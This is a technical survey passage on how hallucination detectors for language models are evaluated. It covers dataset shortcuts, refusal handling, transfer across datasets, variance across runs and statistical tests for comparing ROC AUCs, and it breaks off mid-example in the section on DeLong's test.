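Supplying the passage in the prompt favours TOHA, which measures how strongly a response is connected to the prompt. Many of the attention heads it selects specialise in copying text. Without the passage, the prompt contains little text to copy, and a correct answer recalled from memory could look as weakly connected as an invented one. TOHA's lead on SQuAD with passages therefore gives no reason to expect a lead on the version without them. Perplexity and semantic entropy can work with either version, but they would detect errors in reading the passage when it is supplied and errors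 in recall when it is not.

Refusals can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a model gives 40 wrong answers, 40 correct answers and 20 refusals. Detector A has a ROC AUC of 0.80 on the answers and scores every refusal below every answer, perhaps because the model refuses in a stock phrase to which it assigns a high probability. Detector B has a ROC AUC of 0.75 on the answers and scores every refusal above every answer, perhaps because refusals have little in common with the passage.

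| Treatment of refusals | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Counted as hallucinations | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Counted as correct | 0.87 | 0.50 |

If refusals count as hallucinations, A correctly orders 80% of the pairs involving the 40 wrong answers and none of those involving the 20 refusals, so its AUC is (40 × 0.80 + 20 × 0)/60 = 0.53. B now leads by 0.30, although neither detector has changed.

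Li and colleagues use the first of these rules, and Janiak and colleagues use the second. Bazarova and colleagues state no rule, but under their labelling procedure a refusal to answer an answerable question can't count as grounded, because it can't match the reference answer. It is labelled a hallucination if GPT-4o classifies it as one, and otherwise it is dropped. The paper doesn't report how many refusals remained in the dataset. Since the prompt prescribes a fixed sentence for declining, any remaining refusals would be nearly identical and perhaps easy for some detectors to pick out.

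It makes sense to exclude refusals from a test of false statements and report how many there were, because a refusal contains no claim about the subject. If a test includes unanswerable questions, declining to answer those should count as correct.

### Semantic detectors below 0.5 on SQuAD

Pawar and colleagues tested 13 detectors on 200 SQuAD questions, supplying the passages and sampling ten responses to each question. With GPT-4.1-mini, four of the five detectors that measure disagreement in meaning had a ROC AUC of about 0.45, so they tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than hallucinated ones. The same four scored 0.48 with GPT-5.4.

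| Detector | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Von Neumann entropy | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Best "stacked" classifier | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Von Neumann entropy measures how varied the embeddings are without sorting responses into groups. The stacked classifiers learn from labelled examples and combine semantic scores with token probabilities and response length.

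For GPT-4.1-mini, each of the four low results differs significantly from chance (p ≤ 0.030), but the results are not independent, because all four detectors used the same responses and embeddings.

Pawar and colleagues link the inversion to the format of SQuAD. Correct answers are short phrases from the passage, so a long response suggests hallucination, and length was the strongest clue they found on this dataset. They also found that token entropy was inverted near the start of a response, where hallucinated responses looked more certain than correct ones. They caution that these patterns may reflect the task format and may not hold for hallucinations in general.

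This explains why length helps the stacked classifiers, but it doesn't fully explain why disagreement between samples would be higher for correct answers. The model may have worded correct answers in more varied ways, sometimes giving only a name and sometimes a whole sentence, and the grouping rule may have separated them. If the score only distinguished one group from several, a ROC AUC of 0.454 would mean that correct answers split into several groups about nine percentage points more often than hallucinated ones.

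Reversing the sign of the score would help with GPT-4.1-mini but hurt with GPT-5.1 on the same questions, so it would not be a general remedy.

### Answers in the prompt

A dataset can also reveal the label. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detectors on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of the detectors with 11 other models. They argue that four of the datasets, HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a legal one, can inflate the scores of detectors that read hidden states, because the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. In the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, the model wrote its responses freely and they were labelled afterwards.

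To test how well wording alone identifies hallucinations, the researchers built a control that doesn't use the model's internal states. It measures how many words the hallucinated answer shares with the reference answer, giving rare words more weight. The control reached a ROC AUC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal dataset, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. The researchers conclude that a detector with a similar score may only be picking up the same differences in wording through the hidden states. They consider the problem weakest on TruthfulQA, where they still find a real signal in the hidden states.

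The control is weaker evidence than it seems because it uses the reference answer, which a deployed detector would not have. Wrong answers usually differ in wording from right ones, so such a control can score well even if the prompt contains no clues.

A second experiment, on Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, is more convincing. The probe, a classifier that learns from differences between hidden states at four upper layers, scored 0.96 on HaluEval but only 0.62 when Llama answered the questions freely. Some of this drop may have another cause, since ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's hallucinated answers and a model's own mistakes may be harder to detect. But the HaluEval score is a poor guide to how the probe would perform on a model's own responses.

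The format also helps some detectors more than others, which distorts comparisons between them. On HaluEval, the probe scored 0.96 and SAPLMA scored 0.54. Both scored 0.91 on HaluBench, so someone who tested only on HaluEval would have rejected SAPLMA without good reason.

Several of the paper's figures conflict with each other:

- Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth. Their results table has 0.78 for a detector that measures how much hidden states vary between samples, and 0.39 for PRISM.
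- The text-similarity control scores 0.77 on HaluBench in the results table, but about 0.50 in a figure.
- The probe scores 0.96 on HaluEval in the main table, but 0.64 in a separate table where it was also trained and tested on HaluEval.

The last conflict matters most because 0.64 is close to the 0.62 for free generation. The warning about answers in the prompt is sound in principle, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

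### Task type as a shortcut in RAGTruth

Datasets of freely generated text can still contain shortcuts. RAGTruth includes question answering, news summarisation and a data-to-text task, in which the model describes a business from structured data. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) noticed that models hallucinate much more often on the data-to-text task than on the other two. They then measured ReDeEP's performance on each task separately, which its designers had reported only for all tasks combined.

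Their figures for LLaMA-2-7B imply a test set of 150 responses per task:

| Task | Hallucinated responses | ReDeEP's ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 123 of 150 | 0.40 |
| Question answering | 52 of 150 | 0.64 |
| Summarisation | 51 of 150 | 0.58 |
| All together | 226 of 450 | 0.73 |

The overall score is higher than the score on any single task. This is possible because about 73% of the pairs used to compute it contain responses from different tasks. A detector can rank most of those pairs correctly by giving data-to-text responses higher scores, even if it can't tell a good restaurant description from a bad one.

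Dubanowska and colleagues tested a rule that flags every data-to-text response and no others. It flags 123 of the 226 hallucinated responses (54.4%) and 27 of the 224 correct ones (12.1%), so its ROC AUC is (0.544 + 1 − 0.121)/2 = 0.71. The two versions of ReDeEP score 0.73 and 0.75, and SAPLMA scores 0.70. With LLaMA-2-13B, the rule scores 0.81 and both versions of ReDeEP score 0.82.

In one experiment, a simple classifier could tell from the hidden states in the model's last layer whether a prompt was a data-to-text one, with a ROC AUC of 1.0. Any detector that learns from hidden states could therefore use the task as a shortcut, although the experiment doesn't prove that ReDeEP or SAPLMA does.

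The same problem affects one comparison in the TOHA paper. On all of RAGTruth together, Bazarova and colleagues report ROC AUCs of 0.70 for TOHA and 0.68 for ReDeEP with LLaMA-2-7B, and 0.80 for TOHA and 0.77 for ReDeEP with LLaMA-2-13B. The task rule does about as well as TOHA with both models. In their main results, they score the question-answering and summarisation parts separately, which is more informative.

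### Transfer to an unseen dataset

A detector that has learned a shortcut should fail on a dataset where the shortcut is missing. Dubanowska and colleagues trained classifiers on the hidden states of LLaMA-2-7B and tested them on familiar and unfamiliar data. For SQuAD, they supplied the passages and had a larger Llama model label the answers. ReDeEP has no trained weights, so they transferred its settings instead.

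| Detector | SQuAD, trained on SQuAD | SQuAD, trained on RAGTruth | RAGTruth, trained on RAGTruth | RAGTruth, trained on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Random forest | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| ReDeEP | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.73 | Not reported |

Both classifiers fell to about chance level in both directions. ReDeEP's score on SQuAD was the same whichever dataset was used to choose its settings, so poor transfer doesn't explain its weak performance there. But on Dolly, another dataset with source texts, ReDeEP with LLaMA-3-8B scored 0.62 with settings chosen on Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen on RAGTruth.

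Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they analysed generalises. Most of their results fit that conclusion, but SAPLMA scored 0.55 on SQuAD after training on RAGTruth, and a few scores reached about 0.65 when they transferred detectors between RAGTruth's own tasks.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also found uneven transfer. Their probe scored 0.73 on HaluBench after training on HaluEval, but 0.31, well below chance, after training on RAGTruth. They present the 0.73 as evidence that probes transfer well between datasets of the same format, but by their own classification these two formats differ, because HaluEval has answers in the prompt and HaluBench doesn't.

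TOHA's results look much better. Bazarova and colleagues chose attention heads for Mistral-7B on one dataset, tested them on another, and describe the transfer as strong. On XSum and RAGTruth's news summaries, changing the source of the labelled examples never made a significant difference (p ≥ 0.13). They also found a few heads that separated hallucinated from grounded responses on all three datasets they examined.

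TOHA may transfer to new datasets better than a logistic regression on hidden states. For LLaMA-2-7B, the regression fits 4,096 weights, so it can fit many patterns that are specific to one dataset. TOHA only selects up to ten attention heads, and because these heads are linked to copying, there is some reason to expect them to behave similarly on other texts.

But the significance tests are weak evidence that TOHA transfers robustly. Its score on RAGTruth's news summaries was only 0.60 ± 0.09 before transfer. If the spread was similar afterwards, then with five runs on each side the score would have had to drop by about 0.13 to be significant, so the tests could have missed even a fall to chance level. Bazarova and colleagues give no such tests for CoQA, SQuAD or the long answers in RAGTruth, where TOHA's scores had further to fall, and say only that it remained competitive.

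The two studies tested different detectors on different models, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Settling the matter would require running TOHA and the classifiers on the same pairs of datasets.

### Checks for a dataset

The easiest check is to use the number of tokens in each response as a detector. A ROC AUC far from 0.5, in either direction, means that response length is correlated with the label. This may be because the model's wrong answers really do differ in length from its correct ones or, as with ROUGE-L labels, because of the labelling rule. Comparing detectors on responses of similar length shows whether they pick up anything besides length.

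A text-only baseline can reveal other shortcuts. It can be a simple classifier trained on the words of the prompt and response, or a rule such as "flag every data-to-text response". It should use the same text as the detector and, unlike the control in *PARALLAX*, should not use the reference answer. If it scores about as well as a detector that uses hidden states, the dataset provides little evidence that the hidden states add anything. The detector may still be using a different signal, so the next step is to compare the two where the shortcut can't help, for example within each task.

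Finally, researchers should test a detector on a dataset that played no part in its design. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend this even for detectors that need no training, because someone still has to choose their settings. Researchers should choose the layers, attention heads and direction of the score on one dataset and keep them unchanged on the next. A low AUC on the new dataset can mean that the detector failed to transfer or that the dataset is hard. Training a second copy of the detector on the new dataset helps to distinguish the two, because if that copy does well, the problem is transfer.

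## What the standard deviation over repeated runs measures

A result such as 0.66 ± 0.05 gives a detector's average ROC AUC over several runs and the spread of the values around it. The spread reflects only what the researchers changed between runs. For example, if they changed a classifier's starting weights but kept the test responses fixed, a small spread is no reason to expect a similar score on other responses.

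### What can change between runs

Five things can differ between two evaluations of one detector in one setting: the test responses, the labelled responses used for training or tuning, the random starting weights of a trained classifier, the extra answers that a sampling-based detector draws, and the judge model's verdicts on which responses are hallucinated.

Bazarova and colleagues repeated their evaluation with five data splits. Li and colleagues used one split, but for some results they added a bootstrap, redrawing the test responses at random with replacement 1,000 times and recomputing the ROC AUC each time.

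| What can change | Five splits, Bazarova and colleagues | Main results, Li and colleagues | Bootstrap, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test responses | Varies | Fixed | Varies |
| Training or probe responses | Varies | Fixed | Fixed |
| Classifier's starting weights | Not stated | Fixed | Fixed |
| Extra sampled answers | Apparently fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Judge's verdicts | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

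The standard deviations in one column of a results table can measure different sources of variation. Perplexity's score varies over five splits only because the test responses change. TOHA's score also varies with the choice of probe set, and HaloScope's also varies because its classifier is refitted.

All of these procedures keep the labels fixed. Bazarova and colleagues tried five prompt wordings for labelling CoQA with GPT-4o, and the accuracy of the labels had a standard deviation of 0.044 across the five. The plus-or-minus figures in their main results don't include this variation.

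### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Suppose five runs give ROC AUCs of 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86. The mean is 0.82. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.0040. Dividing by four, one less than the number of runs, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.032. (Some software divides by five unless told otherwise, which gives 0.028.)

The standard deviation describes how far a single run's ROC AUC typically is from the mean. Adding runs makes the estimate of it more precise but doesn't make it systematically smaller.

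The standard error of the mean measures how much the average of five runs would typically differ from the average of infinitely many runs. For independent runs, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 0.032/√5 = 0.014.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose range contains the true value in 95% of repetitions. With five runs, the usual method extends the range 2.78 standard errors on either side of the mean, which gives 0.78 to 0.86. The multiplier is larger than the familiar 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

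A paper could therefore report the same five runs as 0.82 ± 0.03, 0.82 ± 0.01 or 0.82 ± 0.04. A reader who takes a standard error for a standard deviation will think the detector is more than twice as stable as it is.

A standard deviation from five runs is very uncertain. If the runs are independent and roughly normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true value is 0.6 to 2.9 times the calculated value, so for a reported 0.05 it is 0.03 to 0.14. One unusual run can account for most of the standard deviation. In *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a new way of generating answers beat an older one by 3.51, 1.68, 1.74, 1.68 and 1.69 percentage points with five random seeds. The standard deviation of these gains is 0.81 points, but without the first seed it would be 0.03.

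This uncertainty also makes it risky to infer trends from reported spreads. Yang and colleagues average several judgements from their detector's language model and conclude that more judgements make the results more stable. When they increased the number of judgements from one to ten, the spread over five splits fell from 0.041 to 0.027 on CoQA but rose from 0.016 to 0.025 on NQ-Open. With five runs, both changes could easily be due to chance. Averaging judgements also can't remove the variation from different test questions.

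### The Hanley-McNeil formula

Test-item noise can be estimated without repeating anything. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, gave a formula for the standard error of a single ROC AUC:

SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn) }.

Here A is the ROC AUC, m is the number of hallucinated test responses and n is the number of correct ones. Q₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen hallucinated responses both score higher than one randomly chosen correct response. Q₂ is the probability that one hallucinated response scores higher than two correct ones. Both can be estimated from the scores, but published tables rarely contain those. Hanley and McNeil therefore suggested approximations that need only A:

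Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

These are exact if the scores in both classes follow exponential distributions, and usually close enough otherwise.

For Mistral-7B on XSum, a 25% test set has about 75 hallucinated and 112 correct summaries, and TOHA's ROC AUC is 0.66. Then A² = 0.436, Q₁ = 0.493 and Q₂ = 0.525. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.22, 4.21 and 9.90, which add up to 14.34. Dividing by 75 × 112 = 8,400 and taking the square root gives 0.041.

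The second and third terms account for pairs that share a response. One correct summary with an unusually high score can make TOHA misrank up to 75 pairs. Treating the 8,400 pairs as independent would leave only the first term and give a standard error of 0.005, which is eight times too small.

The same calculation for TOHA and HaloScope on all three datasets gives:

| Detector and dataset | Hallucinated and correct test responses | ROC AUC | Estimated standard error | Printed standard deviation |
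|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOHA, CoQA | 194 and 194 | 0.89 | 0.017 | 0.01 |
| TOHA, SQuAD | 78 and 97 | 0.96 | 0.016 | 0.01 |
| TOHA, XSum | 75 and 112 | 0.66 | 0.041 | 0.05 |
| HaloScope, CoQA | 194 and 194 | 0.62 | 0.028 | 0.08 |
| HaloScope, SQuAD | 78 and 97 | 0.92 | 0.023 | 0.07 |
| HaloScope, XSum | 75 and 112 | 0.62 | 0.042 | 0.02 |

These are estimates from the published class counts and rounded ROC AUCs, assuming each test set had the same class balance as the whole dataset.

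TOHA's reported standard deviations are close to the estimates, so test-item noise alone could account for nearly all of its variation. The choice of probe set seems to add little. TOHA also varies more on XSum than on SQuAD, mainly because its ROC AUC is lower on XSum and the standard error shrinks as ROC AUC approaches 1.

On SQuAD, however, HaloScope's printed standard deviation is three times the estimate, and even allowing for the uncertainty of five runs, the true value is probably above 0.04. Most of this variation must have another source, probably the fitting, since an unlucky split may give HaloScope a poor subspace or cut-off. CoQA shows the same pattern. On XSum the printed value is below the estimate, but a spread that small can occur by chance in five runs.

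Yang and colleagues' results only partly support this explanation. With Llama-3.1-8B, HaloScope's spread is more than twice perplexity's on three of four datasets. With Qwen-3-8B, it is larger on two and smaller on two. SAPLMA, which also trains a classifier, varies less than perplexity in seven of the eight settings. Fitting can therefore add a lot of variation or hardly any, depending on the method.

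The formula also helps spot errors. For maximum entropy with Mistral-7B on CoQA, Bazarova and colleagues report 0.73 ± 0.00 in their main results. The estimated standard error is 0.025, so a standard deviation below 0.005 over five different test sets is very unlikely. Another table in the same paper gives 0.73 ± 0.04 for this setting, so at least one of the two spreads is wrong, most likely the 0.00.

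The standard deviation can also be too small for detectors near chance level if researchers choose the direction of the score separately in each run. On a balanced test set of 750 responses, random scores have a mean ROC AUC of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.021. Reversing the scores in every run with an AUC below 0.5 would change this to about 0.517 ± 0.013, which looks like a weak but consistent signal. Yang and colleagues report 0.520 ± 0.012 for EigenScore on CoQA with Llama-3.1-8B, which is close to what random scores would produce if the direction had been chosen on the test labels in each run.

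### Five splits of one pool

Yang and colleagues describe their results as averages over five "independent random splits". The splits may be drawn independently, but their data are not independent because every split divides the same pool of responses.

With the 749 XSum summaries by Mistral-7B, each test set has about 187 summaries. Two test sets share about 47 summaries on average, a quarter of each. The five test sets together contain 935 summaries counting repeats, but only about 570 different ones, so about 180 of the 749 are never tested. Most importantly, if the pool happens to contain unusually easy hallucinations, the AUC will be higher in all five runs.

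The effect on the standard error can be calculated. Let V be the variance of the ROC AUC over fresh test sets of 187 summaries, f the fraction of the pool in each test set, and k the number of splits. ROC AUC behaves roughly like an average over test items, so for a detector that needs no fitting, the variance of the mean over k splits is about

V × [f + (1 − f)/k].

Using more splits shrinks only the second term, because the first comes from the pool. With f = 1/4 and k = 5, the bracket is 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40, so the standard error is √0.40 ≈ 0.63 times that of a single test set.

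| For a ROC AUC of 0.66 on XSum | Standard error for new summaries |
|---|---|
| One test set of 187 | 0.041 |
| Mean over five splits | 0.026 |
| Whole pool of 749, scored once | 0.021 |
| Spread over the splits divided by √5 | 0.016 (too small) |

The last row is the standard error someone would get by treating the splits as independent experiments. The spread across splits is 0.036 rather than 0.041 because test sets from one pool resemble each other more than fresh ones would. Dividing that spread by √5 would be correct only if the test sets were independent. The resulting estimate understates the real uncertainty by almost 40%. With 1,000 splits, this estimate would fall to 0.001, but the real standard error could not fall below 0.021 without more summaries.

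Perplexity, maximum entropy and SelfCheckGPT need no fitting, so testing them on a quarter of the data has no advantage. Scoring the whole pool once halves the test-item error compared with a single 25% subset, and gives a smaller error than averaging five subsets. TOHA could use the 649 responses outside its probe set, which would give a standard error of about 0.022.

For detectors that learn from data, repeated splits show how much the result depends on the training responses. But they show only part of that dependence when the training sets overlap heavily. Yang and colleagues train on three quarters of each dataset, so two training sets share about 75% of their responses. TOHA's probe sets overlap much less, since two random sets of 100 from the XSum pool share only about 13 summaries.

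### When one class is rare

A large test set can still give an imprecise ROC AUC if one class has few members. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) tested six detectors on answers from four small language models to 50 questions from each of three datasets. On ARC-Challenge, a dataset of multiple-choice science questions from school exams, a detector that measures agreement between five sampled answers reached a ROC AUC of 0.932 (95% bootstrap interval 0.883 to 0.976). But only 5 of the 200 answers were hallucinated, so Cherif advises caution.

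The bootstrap interval is probably much too narrow. Its width implies a standard error of about 0.024, but the Hanley-McNeil formula gives 0.079 for 5 hallucinated and 195 correct answers. The bootstrap resamples the same five hallucinated answers, which all happen to score fairly high, so no resample includes one that the detector would miss.

The result is fragile because it is based on only five hallucinated answers. On average, each outscores 93.2% of the correct answers. If a sixth had outscored only half of the correct answers, the ROC AUC would be (5 × 0.932 + 0.5)/6 = 0.86, which is below the bottom of the interval.

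The five hallucinated answers must also all come from one model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the only model with a ROC AUC for this dataset. Cherif reports that for each of the other three models, all ARC-Challenge answers were in the same class. With only five hallucinations in total, those answers must all be correct. On SmolLM2-1.7B's 50 answers alone, the detector scores 0.778, with a standard error of about 0.13. The pooled score is higher because the five hallucinated answers score higher than about 98% of the other models' correct answers. As with the task types in RAGTruth, part of the detector's apparent success comes from distinguishing between groups of responses.

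A shortage of correct answers causes the same problem. On TruthfulQA, the four models hallucinated in 186 of 200 answers. Cherif writes that this high rate provides ample positive samples for discrimination, but it leaves only 14 correct answers to compare them with. The best single setting in the study, with a ROC AUC of 0.915, uses one model's 50 answers, which include only some of those 14.

Li and colleagues' bootstrap intervals are much wider on smaller test sets. For the version of SelfCheckGPT that looks for contradictions, used with Llama-3.2-3B, the interval is 0.829 to 0.863 on TriviaQA, which has 1,964 test responses, and 0.627 to 0.768 on XSum, which has 200. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems with 33 test responses, it is 0.309 to 0.761, a range from far worse than chance to quite good.

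### Which sources of variation are largest

The most systematic measurements come from outside hallucination detection. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) studied two tasks in image analysis, two in language and one in predicting how protein fragments bind to immune molecules. For each source of variation, they ran the training 200 times, changing only the seed for that source.

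Resampling the data caused the most variation. Each resampling run trained a model on a random redraw of the dataset and tested it on the items left out, so both the training and the test data changed. The starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, so their standard deviation was less than about 70% as large. The order of the training examples mattered about as much as the starting weights. On average, so did the search for good settings such as the learning rate. For the three classification tasks, the variation from resampling was close to what the limited size of the test set alone would produce.

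Many researchers vary only the starting weights between runs, since this is easy. Bouthillier and colleagues found it better to vary as many sources of randomness as possible at once, even without repeating the hyperparameter search. If every run uses the same data split or training order, that choice may raise or lower all the scores, and averaging them can't remove the effect. Varying these other sources brought the estimate closer to that of an ideal procedure that repeats everything, with 1/51 of the computation.

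Language-model studies don't all rank the sources of variation in the same order. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model several times, changing only the starting values of the added weights and the order of the data. It put the sampling error of its 1,000-question benchmark at ±3.4 percentage points and found roughly twice as much variation between training runs. This doesn't contradict the older study, because only sampling error shrinks as the test set grows. On a test set of 187 summaries, sampling error is more than twice as large as on 1,000 summaries with the same class balance.

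Some apparent training variation is noise from the evaluation. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examined labels that mark how difficult training problems are for a model. The labels differed between models trained with different seeds, but they also differed when the researchers evaluated one unchanged model twice with freshly sampled answers. Re-evaluating the unchanged model reproduced about 81% of the disagreement between seeds with 32 answers per problem, and about 74% with 128. Researchers therefore need to know how much a single trained model's results vary between evaluations before they attribute a spread to training.

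When a model answers the same questions again, its average score usually changes little. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic-centred language model, ran each benchmark three times with different seeds, and almost 90% of results varied by less than one percentage point. The most variable benchmark had only 100 questions and an average standard deviation of 3.1 points.

But these spreads leave out variation from the choice of questions, which can be much larger. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points over three sampling seeds on 30 competition mathematics problems, with each score averaged over 32 attempts per problem. For a model that solves 45% of the attempts, the standard error from the choice of problems could be as high as about nine points, which it would reach if the model always solved some problems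 and never solved the others. A small spread over repeated samples would likewise be no evidence that a sampling-based hallucination detector's result holds for new questions.

Changing the judge can affect results even when changing the seed has little effect. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) found standard deviations of only 0.012 to 0.044 when language models regenerated their answers with five seeds, but the order of two of the models reversed when a second judge model assessed the answers. *Jais 3* had its judges always choose the most probable token so that they added no random variation, but this does not remove any systematic mistakes the judges make.

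There is less evidence for detectors specifically. *TRACE* (2026) presents a detector of unsafe text and reports results for three seeds, which change the data split and the randomness in training. On Qwen3-8B's responses, the standard deviation of the ROC AUC was only about 0.001. The false positive rate at a fixed threshold varied much more, at 0.061 ± 0.028 for complete responses on one dataset, so a stable ROC AUC doesn't guarantee a stable false positive rate. All three runs reused one learned representation and the same settings, so, according to the paper, the results don't measure variation across the full pipeline.

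Measuring every source of variation by retraining often takes too much compute for large models. *Signal and Noise* (2025) instead proposes measuring how much the score varies between the last few saved versions of a model from a single training run. This substitute is unnecessary for most hallucination detectors, which involve training only a small classifier or no training at all. Generating and labelling responses takes the most work, but the same labelled responses can be reused while the splits and starting weights change.

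### Why one fixed seed is not enough

Li and colleagues fix the random seed at 42, as does Cherif. A seed is the starting number for a program's random number generator, and the same seed produces the same data split, the same starting weights and, on suitable hardware, the same sampled answers. Anyone with the code can then check the published numbers, and if a result changes, the cause is probably a change in the program rather than chance.

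Repeating a run with the same seed doesn't show how much the result varies. If seed 42 happens to put the easiest hallucinations in the test set, everyone who reruns the code will get the same inflated AUC. If a detector's AUC averages 0.66 over many splits with a standard deviation of 0.05, a study that uses one fixed seed could easily report 0.61 or 0.71.

*Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) showed this with reasoning benchmarks. The researchers evaluated each model separately under each of 16 randomly drawn seeds. Results were stable when the seed was fixed but varied between seeds much more than the researchers had expected, especially on small test sets.

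Li and colleagues acknowledge that their bootstrap doesn't repeat the generation of responses, the labelling, the training of detectors or the sampling of extra answers. The bootstrap is still valuable, because test-item noise is probably the largest source of variation for detectors that need no fitting. For a detector that needs fitting, like HaloScope, it could miss most of the variation.

When a paper reports only one seed, the result also doesn't show how the researchers chose it. If a detector's ROC AUC has a standard deviation of 0.03 across seeds, and the researchers run five seeds but report only the best, the published value will be about 0.035 too high on average.

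## Testing whether one detector outperforms another

A higher ROC AUC for one detector than for another may support any of three claims. The narrowest is that the first detector ranked these particular responses better, which follows from the arithmetic and needs no test. A stronger claim is that it would also do better on new responses from the same model and dataset. The strongest is that it tends to do better on new datasets.

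| Claim | What could have come out differently | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Better on these responses | Nothing | Compare the two areas |
| Better on new responses, both detectors fixed | Test responses | DeLong's test or a paired bootstrap |
| Better on new responses, detectors refitted | Test and training responses | Corrected t-test over repeated splits |
| Better across datasets | The choice of datasets | Wilcoxon signed-rank test, one difference per dataset |

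All the tests give a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the detectors were equally good. Researchers usually call a gap significant if p is below 0.05.

Evidence that a detector leads on one dataset doesn't show that it leads on others. With enough SQuAD responses, a lead of 0.01 in ROC AUC becomes practically certain, but it still gives no reason to expect a lead on XSum. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, recommend a formal test across datasets only when there are more than five. With two to five, they suggest testing within each dataset and checking whether the results agree, which they regard as informal evidence.

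### Plus-or-minus ranges and bold type

Two detectors' plus-or-minus ranges, which many readers compare, can overlap even when one detector scores higher on every split. Suppose one detector scores 0.62, 0.64, 0.66, 0.68 and 0.70 on five splits, and another scores 0.64, 0.65, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.72 on the same splits. A paper would report 0.66 ± 0.03 and 0.68 ± 0.04, which overlap from 0.64 to 0.69. Yet the second detector scores higher on every split, by 0.01 to 0.03. The ranges are wide because some splits are harder than others for both detectors, and subtracting the scores split by split cancels out that variation.

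Checking whether confidence intervals overlap is also unreliable, because two detectors can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. If two independent results have the same standard error, their 95% intervals overlap until the results differ by 3.9 standard errors, but a difference of 2.8 is already significant at the 5% level. If the results have a correlation of 0.5, a difference of 2.0 is enough.

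Hussain and Kantarcioglu report an AUC of 0.751 for SAPLMA on TruthfulQA (95% interval 0.727 to 0.773) and 0.729 for their own probe (0.703 to 0.753). They call the two statistically indistinguishable because the intervals overlap. If the results were independent, the interval widths would imply a standard error of 0.017 for the difference, giving p = 0.20. But if the correlation between the results were above about 0.6, SAPLMA's lead would be significant. That is plausible because both detectors are classifiers trained on hidden states of the same model.

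Ranges that don't overlap can also mislead, by making a difference look better established than it is. For LLaMA-2-7B on XSum, Bazarova and colleagues report 0.61 ± 0.01 for LLM-Check and 0.56 ± 0.03 for maximum entropy. These ranges don't overlap, but each test set had only about 60 hallucinated and 127 correct summaries. The estimated standard error of the difference, averaged over five splits, is 0.041 if the two detectors' results are independent and 0.029 if their correlation is 0.5. The p-value would be 0.22 in the first case and 0.08 in the second. LLM-Check's ± 0.01 is probably small by chance.

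Bold type marks the highest number in a column, however small the lead. For Qwen2.5-7B on XSum, SelfCheckGPT and TOHA are both listed at 0.69, but SelfCheckGPT is in bold and TOHA is underlined. If nine detectors all had a true ROC AUC of 0.65 and independent errors of 0.04, the highest score would average about 0.71.

The bold entry can also depend on how the researchers combine their results. Pawar and colleagues tested their detectors on five separate parts of each dataset. For 30 questions about long regulatory documents, averaging the five ROC AUCs puts one of their "gated" classifiers first, with 0.731. Pooling the scores and computing a single ROC AUC lowers that classifier to 0.688 and puts a different detector first, with 0.728.

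### DeLong's test

The standard test for comparing two detectors' ROC AUCs on the same responses comes from *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988). The test makes no assumption about the shape of the score distributions.

1. For each hallucinated response, compute the share of correct responses that it outscores. For each correct response, compute the share of hallucinated responses that outscore it. Ties count half. Do this for both detectors.
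2. For each response, subtract one detector's share from the other's.
3. Compute the variance of these differences among the hallucinated responses and divide it by their number. Do the same for the correct responses, and add the two results. This is the estimated variance of the gap in ROC AUC.
4. Divide the gap by the square root of that variance to get z, and look up z in the normal distribution. A z beyond ±1.96 means p < 0.05.

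We can compare detector A, from the earlier example with seven responses, with a detector C whose only mistake is ranking the third hallucinated response below the first correct one.

| Response (A's score) | Share for A | Share for C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated (0.9) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hallucinated (0.7) | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Hallucinated (0.4) | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Correct (0.8) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
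| Correct (0.5) | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Correct (0.3) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct (0.2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

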